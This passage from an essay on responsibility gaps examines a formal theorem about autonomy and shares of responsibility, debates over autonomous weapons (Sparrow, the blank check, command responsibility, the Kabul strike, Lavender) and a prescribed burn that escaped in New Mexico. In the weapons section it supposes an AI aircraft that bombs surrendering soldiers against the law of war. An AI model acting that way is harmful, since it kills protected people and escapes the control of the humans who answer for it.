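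The hospital example, with five physicians and three agents, has a compound autonomy of only 0.175, far below the threshold, because the agents rarely act without approval. In a third example, 20 officials and staff review the work of four AI systems, but the systems receive no feedback from them. Without a feedback loop, the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the systems are. It also does not apply to a refund agent that works through its queue without adapting to anyone's corrections.

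The figures in these examples are illustrative. Tibebu and Shemtaga also simulated 3,000 random groups, each with five humans and five agents. Some responsibility was missing in every group above the threshold and in none below it. But they calculated the missing amount as 1 − *n*(1 − *A*), which is greater than zero exactly when *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, so only a programming error could have produced a different result. They acknowledge that the simulations check the model's internal consistency, and that testing it on real deployments would require measuring the autonomy of working systems.

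Even below the threshold, "all the responsibility" includes the AI agents' shares. If the loop of three consists of one trader and two agents, the trader can bear at most 37.9% at an autonomy of 0.621. The agents must bear at least 62.1%, and a regulator could not question them about it. Under the Foreseeability Bound, the trader could bear all the responsibility only if she had been certain of the outcome. The axioms therefore rule out almost any case of one fully responsible person, even without considering loops and thresholds, and the theorem's relevance to a named owner depends mainly on whether the Foreseeability Bound is right.

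### A revolver with one loaded chamber

Suppose a man loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, points the gun at someone and pulls the trigger once. The gun fires and kills the victim. The man could predict the death with a probability of one in six, so by the Foreseeability Bound he bears at most a sixth of the responsibility. Completeness requires others to bear the remaining five-sixths, but nobody else was involved. The axioms therefore contradict one another here, even though the case involves no AI agent or feedback loop.

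The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania dealt with a similar killing in *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946). James Malone, aged 17, suggested a game of "Russian poker" to a 13-year-old friend, held a revolver loaded with one cartridge against the boy's side and pulled the trigger three times. The third pull killed the boy. Malone testified that he had not expected the gun to go off, because of where he had put the cartridge. The court described the result as "at least sixty per cent certain" and upheld his conviction for second-degree murder, with a sentence of five to ten years. The odds mattered to the judges because they showed "callous disregard of its likely harmful effects on others", which made the killing murder. How far Malone could foresee the death helped to decide what kind of wrong he had done, but it did not limit his responsibility for the death to 60%.

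Tibebu and Shemtaga cite tort law in support of the Foreseeability Bound, in particular David Kaye's *The Limits of the Preponderance of the Evidence Standard*. That paper discusses proposals to make each defendant pay damages discounted by the probability that he is "in fact liable". Under such a rule, the legal scholar David Fischer explains in *Proportional Liability* (1993), a victim would recover 20% of her damages from a defendant if there were a 20% chance that he caused the harm. These proposals concern doubt after the event about who caused a harm. The man would pay in full, however poorly he could have predicted the shot, because nobody doubts that he fired the revolver.

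Tibebu and Shemtaga also appeal to Kant's principle that "ought implies can", but that principle does not excuse the man with the revolver, who could have put it down. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, an earlier formal study of group responsibility, take the principle to require that a person had an alternative less likely to contribute to the outcome. They say explicitly that the person did not need full control over the outcome. Philosophers also disagree about whether a person must foresee consequences to be responsible for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* treats this dispute as one of the two most significant in its field. The Foreseeability Bound assumes that foresight is required and adds an exact numerical limit.

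The axiom is more plausible as a limit on blame. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) describes ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner. One has live bullets and the others have blanks, but none of them knows who has which. Chockler and Halpern assign the marksman with live bullets a degree of responsibility of 1, the others 0, and each of the ten a degree of blame of 1/10. By the same method, the man with the revolver has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a degree of blame of 1/6. Even the degree of blame is an incomplete moral judgment, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternatives.

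They also point out that a court may care less about what a doctor knew than about what he should have known. The Foreseeability Bound uses what a person actually knew, so it can reward ignorance. If the head of refunds stops reading the error reports, she becomes worse at predicting wrong refusals, and her maximum share of the responsibility falls.

### Whether shares must add up to one

Completeness suits damages, because the payments should add up to the customer's loss, but it suits other kinds of responsibility less well. In Chockler and Halpern's model, each of the six people who vote for the winner of a 6–5 election has a degree of responsibility of 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. Their degrees add up to 6. If the winner gets all 11 votes, each voter has a degree of 1/6, because five others would have had to switch before that vote mattered, and the total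 is 11/6. The total can also be below 1. When two children throw stones at a bottle and the first stone breaks it, the child who threw that stone has a degree of 1/2 and the other has a degree of 0, so the total is 1/2 even though nobody else was involved.

Tibebu and Shemtaga give three reasons for requiring shares of responsibility to total 1. They say that Roman law found a defendant for every actionable harm, that Bovens regards unallocated responsibility as a failure of accountability, and that a legal test of causation divides all responsibility among the causes. But the Roman rule does not imply that defendants hold fractions of one total. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention joint and several liability, under which each defendant is liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. Bovens does not define accountability as a share either. Two people can each owe a forum a full explanation, just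 as Kiener's Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash.

The causal test is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". As Braham and van Hees explain it, something is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without it. The test gives a yes or no answer, so it cannot supply fractions. Braham and van Hees's own completeness condition requires only that at least one person is responsible for each outcome. The trading loop at 0.700 could meet that condition, since each member may still hold up to 30%.

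Tibebu and Shemtaga consider a weaker version of Completeness, in which the shares need only reach some fraction of 1. For a loop of three that has to allocate half the responsibility, the threshold rises from 0.667 to 0.833. This version still assumes that responsibility is a fixed quantity to which each member contributes. Oddly, this means the trading firm could fill its missing tenth by adding one more employee to the loop, whose 30% would raise the possible total to 120%. In real organisations, as the ferry disaster showed, adding people usually makes it harder to establish who should answer for what.

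### The person who built the loop

The decision to connect the refund agent, the fraud agent and the clerk made the crockery habit possible, but the model leaves it out. Tibebu and Shemtaga take the connections between members as given and ask who could change the outcome by acting differently within them. If the model counted building the loop as an action, the builder would have a causal effect and Attributability would no longer exclude her. Her ability to predict the outcome would still limit her share, but the proof in its present form would fail at its first step.

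The same step is questionable even for less important outsiders. Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that nobody outside the loop can change what its members do, in order to show that some outcomes depend only on the loop. But a compliance officer who sends a trader a warning may change what the trader does next. The trading firm they describe has 18 densely connected members and 77 loops that mix humans with agents, so it is hard to see how three members could be free of influence from the other 15.

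Medsker and Virmani warn that explaining a failure by a system's "autonomous nature" distracts from the human decisions about its permissions and deployment. The theorem can have the same effect, because its analysis of who is responsible begins only after someone has made those decisions.

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) uses a different formal model, in which a person is responsible for an outcome if, at some point, she had a strategy that would have prevented it. In one example, a university dean can decide a question herself or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by majority. No committee member can secure either result alone, so none is individually responsible. The dean is responsible whatever the committee decides, because she could have decided the other way herself instead of passing the question on.

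Naumov and Tao prove that, when everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure for yes-or-no decisions leaves no responsibility gap if and only if every possible course of events includes a point at which one person could have secured either answer. They call such a procedure an elected dictatorship. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) contains a companion theorem that any procedure in which responsibility cannot diffuse must also be an elected dictatorship. Both results favour giving one person real authority, whereas Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem seems to count against a single accountable person. The results differ because they define responsibility differently. Naumov and Tao base it on the power to prevent an outcome, regardless of the outcome's probability.

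Naumov and Tao's model fits the head of refunds fairly well if she could have left the requests to her clerks. When people lack information, they think a person is responsible only if she also knew which choice would prevent the outcome. The head of refunds could not have known that the loop would start refusing requests over broken crockery, but she did know that the agent could not refuse anyone if she never switched it on.

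### From information to probability

Tibebu and Shemtaga's second step, that nobody can predict the outcome with a probability above 1 − *A*, also has a gap. They infer this limit from their argument that members of the loop can have at most a fraction 1 − *A* of the information that would settle the outcome. But people can predict a very common outcome with no information about the particular occasion. In a town where it rains on 99 days out of 100, anyone can forecast rain with 99% confidence without looking at the sky.

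The full proof tries to close this gap by counting how often a member can predict an agent's action. If *x* is executive autonomy and *e* is epistemic autonomy, she is right when the agent does what humans approve, a fraction 1 − *x* of its behaviour, and when it acts on its own from beliefs she can see, a fraction *x*(1 − *e*). These add up to 1 − *xe*, or one minus the compound autonomy. The proof in effect counts her as wrong on all other occasions. But if the hidden part of a trading agent's policy leads it to buy the same stock nine times out of ten, a colleague who always expects that purchase will usually be right. She may not even need to predict the purchase, since many different trades can lead to the same type of outcome, such as a loss.

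For the simpler case of one observer and one agent, Tibebu and Shemtaga start with a more careful limit, which is the outcome's ordinary probability plus an amount that depends on the observer's information. Their final formula leaves out the ordinary probability, and they do not explain why.

The refund agent has an error rate of 0.2% and makes 10,000 independent decisions a month, so the chance of a month without a wrong refund is about two in a billion. The head of refunds can be practically certain of at least one, even if she knows nothing about the agent's beliefs. But if the agent belonged to a loop with a compound autonomy of 0.9, the theorem would limit her probability to 10%.

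Rare outcomes cause the opposite problem. Suppose a leak of customer records has a one in 10,000 chance of happening, and nobody in a loop of three has any warning of it. Each can predict it with a probability of one in 10,000, so their shares cannot add up to more than three in 10,000, even if the agents have hardly any autonomy. The claim that a group below the threshold can always allocate all the responsibility is also wrong. Staying below the threshold keeps the limits on foresight high enough, but doesn't ensure that anyone's foresight reaches those limits. Tibebu and Shemtaga rely on the NESS test to fill this gap, but the test identifies causes and doesn't measure how well anyone could predict their effects. The conflict between the Foreseeability Bound and Completeness comes from the rarity of the outcome, as with the revolver, and would arise just as easily in an office with no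 AI agents.

### The trilemma and shared accountability

Tibebu and Shemtaga present their result as a trilemma. An organisation can have any two of these, but not all three: agents above the autonomy threshold, shares of responsibility that reflect who caused and foresaw what, and a complete allocation of responsibility. Their example of giving up the second is designating a human overseer who had no effect on the outcome. This is a fair criticism of naming a figurehead, but it does not apply to a manager who approved the loop and could have shut it down.

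Tibebu and Shemtaga add that transparency and audits cannot solve the problem while autonomy stays the same. For transparency, this is largely true by definition, because when staff can see more of an agent's beliefs, its epistemic autonomy falls, and so does its compound autonomy. A tool that reduced the trading agents' compound autonomy from 0.700 to 0.660 would bring the firm back below the threshold. They would say the tool had made the agents less autonomous, even if the agents went on making exactly the same trades.

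To avoid the impossibility, they prefer to assign accountability to coalitions as well as individuals. The refund agent, the fraud agent and the clerk could then jointly hold the part of the responsibility that none of them can hold alone. They suggest mathematical tools for this but leave the details to a later paper. One of these tools is Shapley values, which divide a joint result according to what each member adds to the possible groupings of the others. They also say the impossibility disappears in traditions such as Ubuntu and Confucian ethics, if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome. A coalition would still need someone to speak for it when a customer or regulator asked for an explanation, and a named person could do that.

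Little has been published in response to the theorem. Robert Blanchette accepts it and reports that he reached the same result independently. He applies it to legal disputes over criminal risk scores, algorithmic discrimination and AI-assisted medicine. He thinks institutions should refuse to give a system authority when nobody can establish who or what caused its decisions. His paper does not settle whether the Foreseeability Bound and Completeness are reasonable requirements.

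The last two steps of the proof are sound if one grants the four axioms, the technical assumptions, the limit on prediction and the existence of an outcome that only the loop affects. They prove that, above the threshold, the members' individual shares cannot add up to the whole responsibility for at least one type of outcome. This does not rule out accountability in Bovens's sense, because the head of refunds can still owe the customer a full explanation of why she connected the two agents, what she checked and how soon she noticed that people with broken crockery were not getting refunds.

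## The commander who accepts responsibility for an autonomous weapon in advance

Matthias expected society to keep using learning machines despite the responsibility gap. Sparrow (2007) drew the opposite conclusion about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. In *Killer Robots*, he argued that an army should not use a weapon if nobody can fairly answer for the people it kills.

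Suppose a column of enemy soldiers lays down its weapons and signals that it wants to surrender. An AI-controlled aircraft registers the surrender and bombs the soldiers anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. It makes no targeting error, and its orders are clear. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but this aircraft has no pilot.

### From responsibility to a ban

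Sparrow's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An army may use a type of weapon only if someone can normally be responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. If a weapon is autonomous enough, the only candidates are its programmer, the commander who sent it and the machine itself.
3. None of these can fairly be responsible.
4. Therefore armies should not use such weapons.

Sparrow has moral and practical reasons for the first premise. An army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. In practice, nobody could prosecute war crimes without identifying the criminals. The premise allows for accidents and rules out only weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He counts anti-personnel mines among these because nobody decides whom a mine will kill.

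The programmer may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army took on that risk. If the weapon also learns from experience, the programmer can neither predict nor control its choices, and blaming him would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. A court could lock up or destroy the machine, but Sparrow would not call this punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy. If it suffered in that way, armies would have no reason to prefer it to human soldiers, because its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death.

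The commander is harder to rule out, because an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible when a shell lands in the wrong place, even though nobody can predict where each shell will fall. Sparrow accepts that the same may be true of a weapon that is merely unpredictable, which he thought described the weapons of 2007. He rejects the comparison for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders influence its actions without determining them.

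Sparrow's argument therefore depends less on unpredictability than it first appears to, as his comparison with child soldiers confirms. A child sent to kill one man may be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height. Sparrow's objection is that the child makes decisions the adult does not control, yet is too young to answer for them.

But he does not explain what choosing a target involves beyond behaving in complicated ways that nobody can fully predict. He calls the sense in which such a weapon "could" attack the wrong target "somewhat mysterious". The child soldier is also an awkward example for him, because international law makes it a war crime to recruit children under 15 or use them in combat, whatever they go on to do. A commander could be accountable for sending the weapon in the same way that the adult is accountable for sending the child.

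Sparrow considers requiring a human to approve every attack but expects this to work only for a while. Air combat may become too fast for people, and an enemy can jam the radio link between the weapon and its supervisor. A pilot who fires at a symbol that an AI system has marked as hostile already relies on the system to identify the target. He concludes that using highly autonomous weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

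### The blank check

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree that assigning the blame to an officer would be unfair. They propose instead that, before any autonomous weapon goes into action, a president or general volunteer to take the blame, and any praise, for whatever such weapons do. She would know that the weapons make their own decisions. Her agreement would be enough to make her responsible, even if nothing else connected her with the results.

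Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility, because the signer does not know how much she will have to answer for. Signing is a condition of holding the office, and in return she gets its prestige. If nobody is willing to sign, the army must not deploy the weapons. Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse these weapons, and they suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, since the answers might be enough to stop development. They also expect a general who could be punished for a massacre to work hard to prevent one.

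Sparrow would withhold autonomous weapons because he thinks nobody can fairly be held responsible for them, whereas Champagne and Tonkens would allow them if someone agrees in advance to take responsibility.

Proponents of accepting responsibility in advance cite the ship's captain as their main precedent. She takes the blame for her officers' conduct even when nobody can trace it to anything she did. Filler gives a similar example in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter on military AI. Under US Navy Regulations, a captain who was asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently caused a collision is still responsible, and she loses her command. But he adds that the services do not punish leaders for every failure, and that they remove those who failed to build an organisation that could act responsibly without constant supervision. The captain therefore answers for her own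 conduct in training and organising her crew. Her case does not show that signing to accept responsibility can make someone blameworthy for a task she carried out well.

### Whether consent can create blame

Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, assumes for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps exist and asks whether a person can close one by declaring herself responsible. Some declarations do have this kind of power, as when a promise creates an obligation or a patient's consent gives a surgeon permission to operate.

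He thinks that no declaration can create blame. Suppose the general tested the weapon thoroughly, set sensible limits and had good reasons to use it, but it still bombed the surrendering soldiers. She was not at fault, so blaming her merely because she signed a declaration would be as misplaced as hating someone merely because she had declared herself worthy of hatred. If she had instead ignored a series of failed tests, she would be to blame for that whether or not she had signed anything.

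Defenders of the blank check might appeal to strict liability, since some criminal offences require no fault. Kiener replies that these are mostly minor regulatory offences with little stigma, and that they usually place the burden of a dangerous activity on the people who benefit most from it. A conviction for killing prisoners would carry severe stigma, and the general is not the main beneficiary of a weapon that protects her soldiers and her country.

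Volunteering does not make it fair to hold a commander responsible for an autonomous weapon's actions. If she has to sign once, on taking office, she cannot foresee what she will be liable for and has no further choice while she holds the post. If she can decide each time, she may refuse, and then no one is responsible for what the weapon does.

Kiener argues that a person can take on answerability by declaration. The general would owe the victims' families an explanation and an apology, and she would have to find out how they were coping and take precautions against a repetition. He thinks it matters to victims that someone owes them these things, because otherwise their loss looks like a natural misfortune for an insurance company to handle. Answerability is a much lighter burden than punishment, so an institution may fairly make it part of a post. People who helped to develop or use the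 machine can also accept it after the harm, and they may have a duty to do so if the harm is severe and nobody else can.

In *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, Champagne and Tonkens (2023) extend the blank check to robots of every kind and defend it against this criticism. They point out that nobody may switch on the robot until someone has vouched for it, so the harm would not have happened without the signature. They consider this indirect contribution, accepted voluntarily, enough for blame. They reject accepting responsibility after the harm, which they compare to a Hollywood celebrity asking to go to prison for the genocide in Darfur. Accepting it afterward also comes too late to deter anyone, whereas someone who has to sign first will consider the decision more carefully.

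The general's signature helped make the harm possible, but so did fuelling the aircraft, and contributing to a harm does not by itself put someone at fault. If signing was reckless, she was at fault and would be to blame without any special agreement. The celebrity example is weak against Kiener, who allows only people involved with the machine to take responsibility for it. The point about deterrence is stronger, although a general might also be careful because she could be questioned in public and lose her post.

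Champagne and Tonkens mention parents who guarantee a grown child's mortgage, which is a more useful precedent. If the child stops paying, the bank can demand the money from the parents without showing that they did anything wrong. So consent can create a liability to pay as well as a duty to answer, even if it cannot make anyone blameworthy.

Sparrow's first premise may require only that a commander accept responsibility in advance. He says that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. A commander who has agreed to answer for the weapon can tell them why she sent it, but she may be unable to tell them why it bombed men who were surrendering.

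Harms that nobody had thought of are a further difficulty. Champagne and Tonkens say that accepting these is "simply part of the bargain", yet they also say that one can hardly blame an engineer for an "unknown-unknown". They try to reconcile these claims by arguing that anyone who activates an autonomous machine knows that it may surprise her. But someone who knows only this can identify few precautions, as with the head of refunds. A general who took those few precautions could still owe an explanation and compensation, but she would not deserve blame.

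### The moral gambit

In a 2022 version of the proposal, called the "moral gambit", anyone who designs, develops or deploys an autonomous weapon accepts moral responsibility in advance for its unforeseen actions, while hoping that none will do harm. She accepts blame as a judgment on her own character, not only as the holder of a post, so nobody can order her to accept it and it cannot come automatically with a rank, whereas the holder of an office has to sign the blank check.

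Under this proposal, the army also has obligations to the volunteer. It should buy systems that people can interpret, test how predictable they are, train her to understand them and give her the records of their development. It should also have a process for repairing harm, and auditors should check the weapons and how the army buys and uses them.

The proposal allows a commander to accept responsibility in advance only for weapons meant to disable equipment or to incapacitate people without killing or permanently injuring them. With a lethal weapon, she would be gambling with other people's lives. Civilians are immune from attack, so she may not gamble on a machine's ability to recognise them. Soldiers may have given up that immunity, but only on the understanding that anyone who kills them will do so intentionally.

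This restriction is hard to defend on grounds of unpredictability alone. An artillery officer who fires near a village also risks other people's lives, and stray shells kill soldiers nobody aimed at. A weapon meant only to stop vehicles may kill a driver. A weapon's purpose matters, but so do the probability of an unlawful death and the officer's power to reduce it, and neither depends only on whether the weapon is lethal.

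### Free acceptance and real consequences

A junior officer who refuses to accept responsibility for an autonomous weapon may damage her career. Champagne and Tonkens say that someone forced to accept responsibility is not liable, and that whoever forced her should be held responsible instead. They would also let frontline soldiers put their unwillingness on record. In a later article, they describe people whom others have volunteered as "voluntold" and regard such assignments as unjust. But they allow an employer to make this responsibility part of a job if the person knows about it when she accepts.

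That is reasonable for a new recruit, but less so for the retailer's head of refunds if her employer introduces an AI agent after she has worked there for ten years and tells her she now answers for it. If she can refuse only by resigning, her signature is weak evidence of consent.

Senior officers can usually refuse responsibility with fewer consequences for themselves, which is a reason to ask them to accept it. But lower-ranking officers who work with the weapon often understand its risks in a particular place better, and reports tend to lose detail as they move up the chain of command. Filler holds that a commander who cannot explain when, why and under what conditions a system is reliable "has not earned the authority" to delegate lethal action to it. An army would therefore have to brief its generals much more thoroughly, or give well-informed junior officers a real right to refuse.

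A commander's acceptance of responsibility, even if free and well informed, makes little difference if nobody holds her to it. On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and seven children. The Pentagon first said the strike had been necessary to prevent an attack by Islamic State, and later called it a tragic mistake. Its investigation found no violation of law. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, approved a recommendation by two senior commanders that nobody be punished.

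Critics of the moral gambit cite this case to show that armed forces rarely impose consequences on their own members, even for a widely publicized wrongful killing. In 2014, Amnesty International found one reason in the structure of the US military justice system, where a commander decides whether a case goes to trial and may have an interest in avoiding questions about his or her own judgment. This arrangement places the forum, in Bovens's sense, too close to the actor it is supposed to judge.

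The people involved in the Kabul strike may have made an honest and reasonable mistake, in which case they did not deserve punishment. But the organisation that made the mistake also judged whether it was reasonable. Champagne and Tonkens concede that powerful people often escape accountability, but reply that a signature at least identifies the right person to blame. Identifying that person is of limited use when the forum is unwilling to judge them.

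The critics also have the opposite worry, that if the system did work, officers who expected blame for accidents but not for inaction might leave life-saving machines in storage. In the early 1980s, a team at the US Food and Drug Administration was ready to recommend approval of genetically engineered insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Their supervisor accepted the evidence but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Champagne and Tonkens answer that less autonomous machines might provide most of the benefits. That may be true of delivery robots, but it is less likely where an enemy jams the radio link or a fight is too fast for people to follow.

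### What a commander knew or should have known

International criminal law already makes commanders answer for crimes that other people committed. A court has to establish three things:

- The commander had effective control over the subordinates.
- She knew, or had reason to know, of their crimes.
- She failed to prevent the crimes or to punish them.

The doctrine is much narrower than a blank check, because a commander is not guilty of failing to prevent a massacre she had no reason to suspect. It does support one part of the case for naming an accountable person, since she can be guilty without having foreseen which soldier would shoot which prisoner.

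The comparison between soldiers and a machine fails at several points. Soldiers who murder prisoners commit a crime, and the commander is guilty because of what she knew about it. A weapon has no criminal intent, so its attack is not a subordinate's crime that she could know about. She can discipline soldiers, who can understand her orders and fear the consequences of disobeying them. She can withdraw or repair a weapon but not punish it. A soldier's threats or earlier cruelty may also warn her, while a weapon may behave perfectly until its first unlawful attack.

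In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a 2025 reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, Bo notes that many people regard the commander's responsibility as a solution to the accountability gap. She cites Alessandra Spadaro's article *A Weapon is No Subordinate* on this question.

A court could instead treat the weapon as something the commander used, and ask whether launching it was a risk she should not have taken. War crimes in the conduct of hostilities now generally require direct intent, but Bo expects the law to shift roughly this way, towards guilt for failing to supervise a system or for taking foreseeable risks with it. When Bo wrote, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

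Governments agree on the general principle that responsibility stays with humans. In 2019 the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons declared that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that people remain responsible for how the US military develops and uses AI and for the outcomes. Filler reports that China took a similar position in a paper for the UN talks.

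These statements leave open which person should answer for a particular attack, and what she must be able to control. According to Filler, the United States and several of its allies increasingly reject the idea that control means being able to interrupt every decision. They ask instead whether the system stays within the commander's intent. On this view, the commander exercises judgment beforehand, when she decides what kinds of target the weapon may attack and under what limits. The head of refunds does much the same when she caps the size of the refunds her agent may decide on alone.

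### The people whom refusal would harm

Suppose an army has to destroy a rocket launcher beside a block of flats. Its officers expect artillery to kill ten civilians and an autonomous weapon to kill two, though nobody can predict how those two would die. If the commander chooses artillery because responsibility for it is clearer, about eight more people will die.

Filler argues that a commander who makes such a choice does not stay innocent, because she accepts avoidable deaths "for the sake of moral safety". He considers this a case of dirty hands, the old problem of leaders who do harm whatever they choose.

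Sparrow could reply that the number of deaths is not all that matters, since an army may not torture prisoners even if doing so would save more people than it harms. But it is hard to see how the artillery shows more respect for the ten people it kills. Saving lives also conflicts with accountability only if nobody can answer for the autonomous weapon. If the commander can explain why she chose it and what limits she set, she can save the eight and remain accountable.

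This argument depends on the two estimates being reliable. Filler would not let an army use a system that nobody can reliably understand in the conditions where it will fight, and he thinks a simpler weapon may be preferable to a more advanced but inscrutable one. Bo doubts that armies can compare the two estimates at all. They measure accuracy on samples of data that may not resemble the next battle, and many states admit that it is hard to train systems to recognise people who are wounded or surrendering. There are also few statistics on how often human soldiers attack the wrong target.

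The rate is unknown. If the weapon might kill between one and 30 civilians, an estimate of two gives the commander little reason to prefer it. She may also be able to wait until the residents have left, in which case neither weapon is the right choice.

### Gaps that human soldiers already leave

Bo reports a related argument from Heller, that human war already includes deaths for which nobody is criminally responsible. A soldier who attacks a vehicle honestly believing it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, even if the people inside are civilians. The same is true of a soldier whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. On Heller's argument, the lack of a responsible person counts against autonomous weapons only if they cause more such deaths. He expects them to cause fewer, because he thinks they will identify targets more accurately.

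This is a good reply to anyone who demands a culprit for every death. It is less effective against Sparrow, who allows for accidents and objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. A weapon might kill far fewer civilians than human soldiers would and still leave nobody responsible for most of those deaths. Heller's examples are also about criminal guilt, but the soldier who mistook a car for a tank can still explain what he saw and why he fired.

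Bo accepts that the gap already exists, but not that it is inevitable. She cites the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in an air strike can believe that the mistake was someone else's. The analyst thinks that the commander demanded an unrealistic estimate of casualties, and the commander thinks that the intelligence was bad. If the strike also involves AI, each of them can blame that too.

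She also thinks that comparing humans with machines misdescribes how armies use AI, because armies mostly combine the two. Her example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used to mark people in Gaza as targets. A source told *+972 Magazine* that staff often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. An officer could accept responsibility for each of those decisions and still be unable to tell a family much about why their son was on the list.

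## The burn boss who answers for a fire that may escape

A burn boss also starts something she cannot fully control, but she usually has more time than a commander to prepare and a better idea of the odds. In prescribed burning, land managers set fire to dead wood and undergrowth in suitable weather so that a later wildfire will have less to burn. The burn boss is in charge on the day and decides whether to light the fire, whether to continue and when to stop, though she can't predict where every ember will land.

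Leaving a forest unburned is risky too. After a century of firefighting, many pine forests in the American West are crowded with young trees and fallen branches, which make wildfires more intense. Randy Moore, chief of the US Forest Service in 2022, admitted that nobody can guarantee that a burn won't escape, but said that the alternative was more large and destructive wildfires (E&E News, *N.M. debacle won’t deter Forest Service prescribed burns*). A burn boss who refuses to light a fire also accepts a risk, though few people would trace a wildfire ten years later to her refusal.

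### The plan and the decision to light

Most of a burn boss's control comes before ignition. The U.S. Forest Service's *Prescribed Fire Plan* (2022) for the Gallinas watershed in New Mexico follows a national template. The plan rates the burn's complexity, states the qualification the burn boss must hold, and has signature lines for its preparer, a technical reviewer and the local official who approves it.

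The plan also contains the prescription, the range of weather and fuel conditions in which the crew may burn. At Gallinas the relative humidity had to be at least 12%, and the wind at flame height could not exceed 8 mph. Part of the crew lights the fire, and the rest wait along the boundary to put out anything that crosses it. The plan also lists contingency resources, the extra crews and engines the burn boss can call in if her own people cannot control the fire.

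On the day of the burn, she completes a go/no-go checklist and has the crew light a test fire in a spot that resembles the rest of the area. If the test fire behaves as she expects, the crew continues. If conditions move outside the prescription, the U.S. Forest Service requires the crew to stop lighting.

The burn boss shares the authority with other people. At Gallinas, the district ranger had to authorise the burn for a set period, and only the ranger could formally declare an escaped fire a wildfire. But the authorisation covered all of April, so the burn boss still had to decide whether a particular morning was suitable.

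### The odds of an escape

According to the U.S. Forest Service's *National Prescribed Fire Program Review* (2022), the agency lights about 4,500 prescribed fires a year, covering 1.3 million acres, and 99.84% of them go to plan. About one burn in 625 escapes, or about seven a year. GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, also gives about seven. In a 2022 statement, the Forest Service gave the number as "about six", although the percentage it quoted implies seven.

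If escapes were independent, there would be between 3 and 13 a year in about 95% of years. A burn boss who led 100 average burns in her career would have about a 15% chance of at least one escape.

A burn boss therefore usually knows roughly how often burns escape, but not which ones will, like the head of refunds whose agent gets 0.2% of its decisions wrong. But the damage from escapes varies more, so knowing how often they happen tells a burn boss little about how often they become disasters. A wrong refund affects one customer, while two escapes in 2022 merged and burned 341,735 acres, more than a quarter of the area that the Forest Service deliberately burns in a typical year.

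The average can also mislead about a particular day. Drought makes many burns riskier at once, so escapes are not really independent. A burn boss therefore has to judge whether the day's conditions resemble those of the burns that produced the 99.84% average.

### The Las Dispensas burn

On 6 April 2022, a Forest Service crew set out to burn about 150 acres of the Las Dispensas unit, part of the Gallinas project. The project was meant to protect the water supply of about 17,000 people in and around Las Vegas, New Mexico. Ash from a wildfire had polluted that supply in 2000. The burn boss had led at least 12 burns since 2015. That morning's forecast put the lowest humidity between 9% and 13%, so he knew the air might become too dry.

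The U.S. Forest Service's *Gallinas-Las Dispensas Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review* (2022) reconstructs what happened next:

- **11:34:** The crew lit the test fire. A single tree went up in flames, but an hour later the burn boss judged the test successful.
- **About 14:26:** Burning trees threw embers across the boundary and started a fire of 10 by 20 feet. The crew contained it at a quarter of an acre.
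- **15:45:** After a pause because of shifting winds, the crew began lighting again. They had stopped by 15:55.
- **16:06:** The burn boss reported about a dozen new fires and asked for the contingency crews, who were at a training event in Taos.
- **16:38:** The district ranger declared a wildfire, which became the Hermits Peak fire.

A second burn in the same ranger district had already gone wrong without anyone noticing. Crews had burned piles of wood there in January, under varying amounts of snow. The Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *Gallinas Canyon Pile Prescribed Burn Declared Wildfire Review 2022* (2022) records that this burn led to the Calf Canyon fire in April, which merged with the Hermits Peak fire. Together they destroyed at least 160 homes and more than 900 other structures.

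Moore wrote that until recently, a pile fire smouldering underground for months, through several snowstorms, and then resurfacing was almost unheard of. The Calf Canyon fire was therefore closer to an unknown kind of failure than Las Dispensas was. But a fire that nobody has fully put out is a familiar danger, and going back to check the piles for heat is an obvious precaution.

### What the burn boss could have known

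The Forest Service's reviewers concluded that the Las Dispensas crew had followed an approved plan and had believed conditions were within its limits. They also found serious faults in the plan, which did not allow for the grass that grew after earlier thinning. Contractors later cleared a strip along the boundary and left the cut branches 66 feet inside it, where they burned fiercely and set trees alight. The plan called for a crew that could clear about 1,500 feet of fireline an hour, but the reviewers calculated that catching an escape would require nearly 3,200 feet an hour, even on optimistic assumptions.

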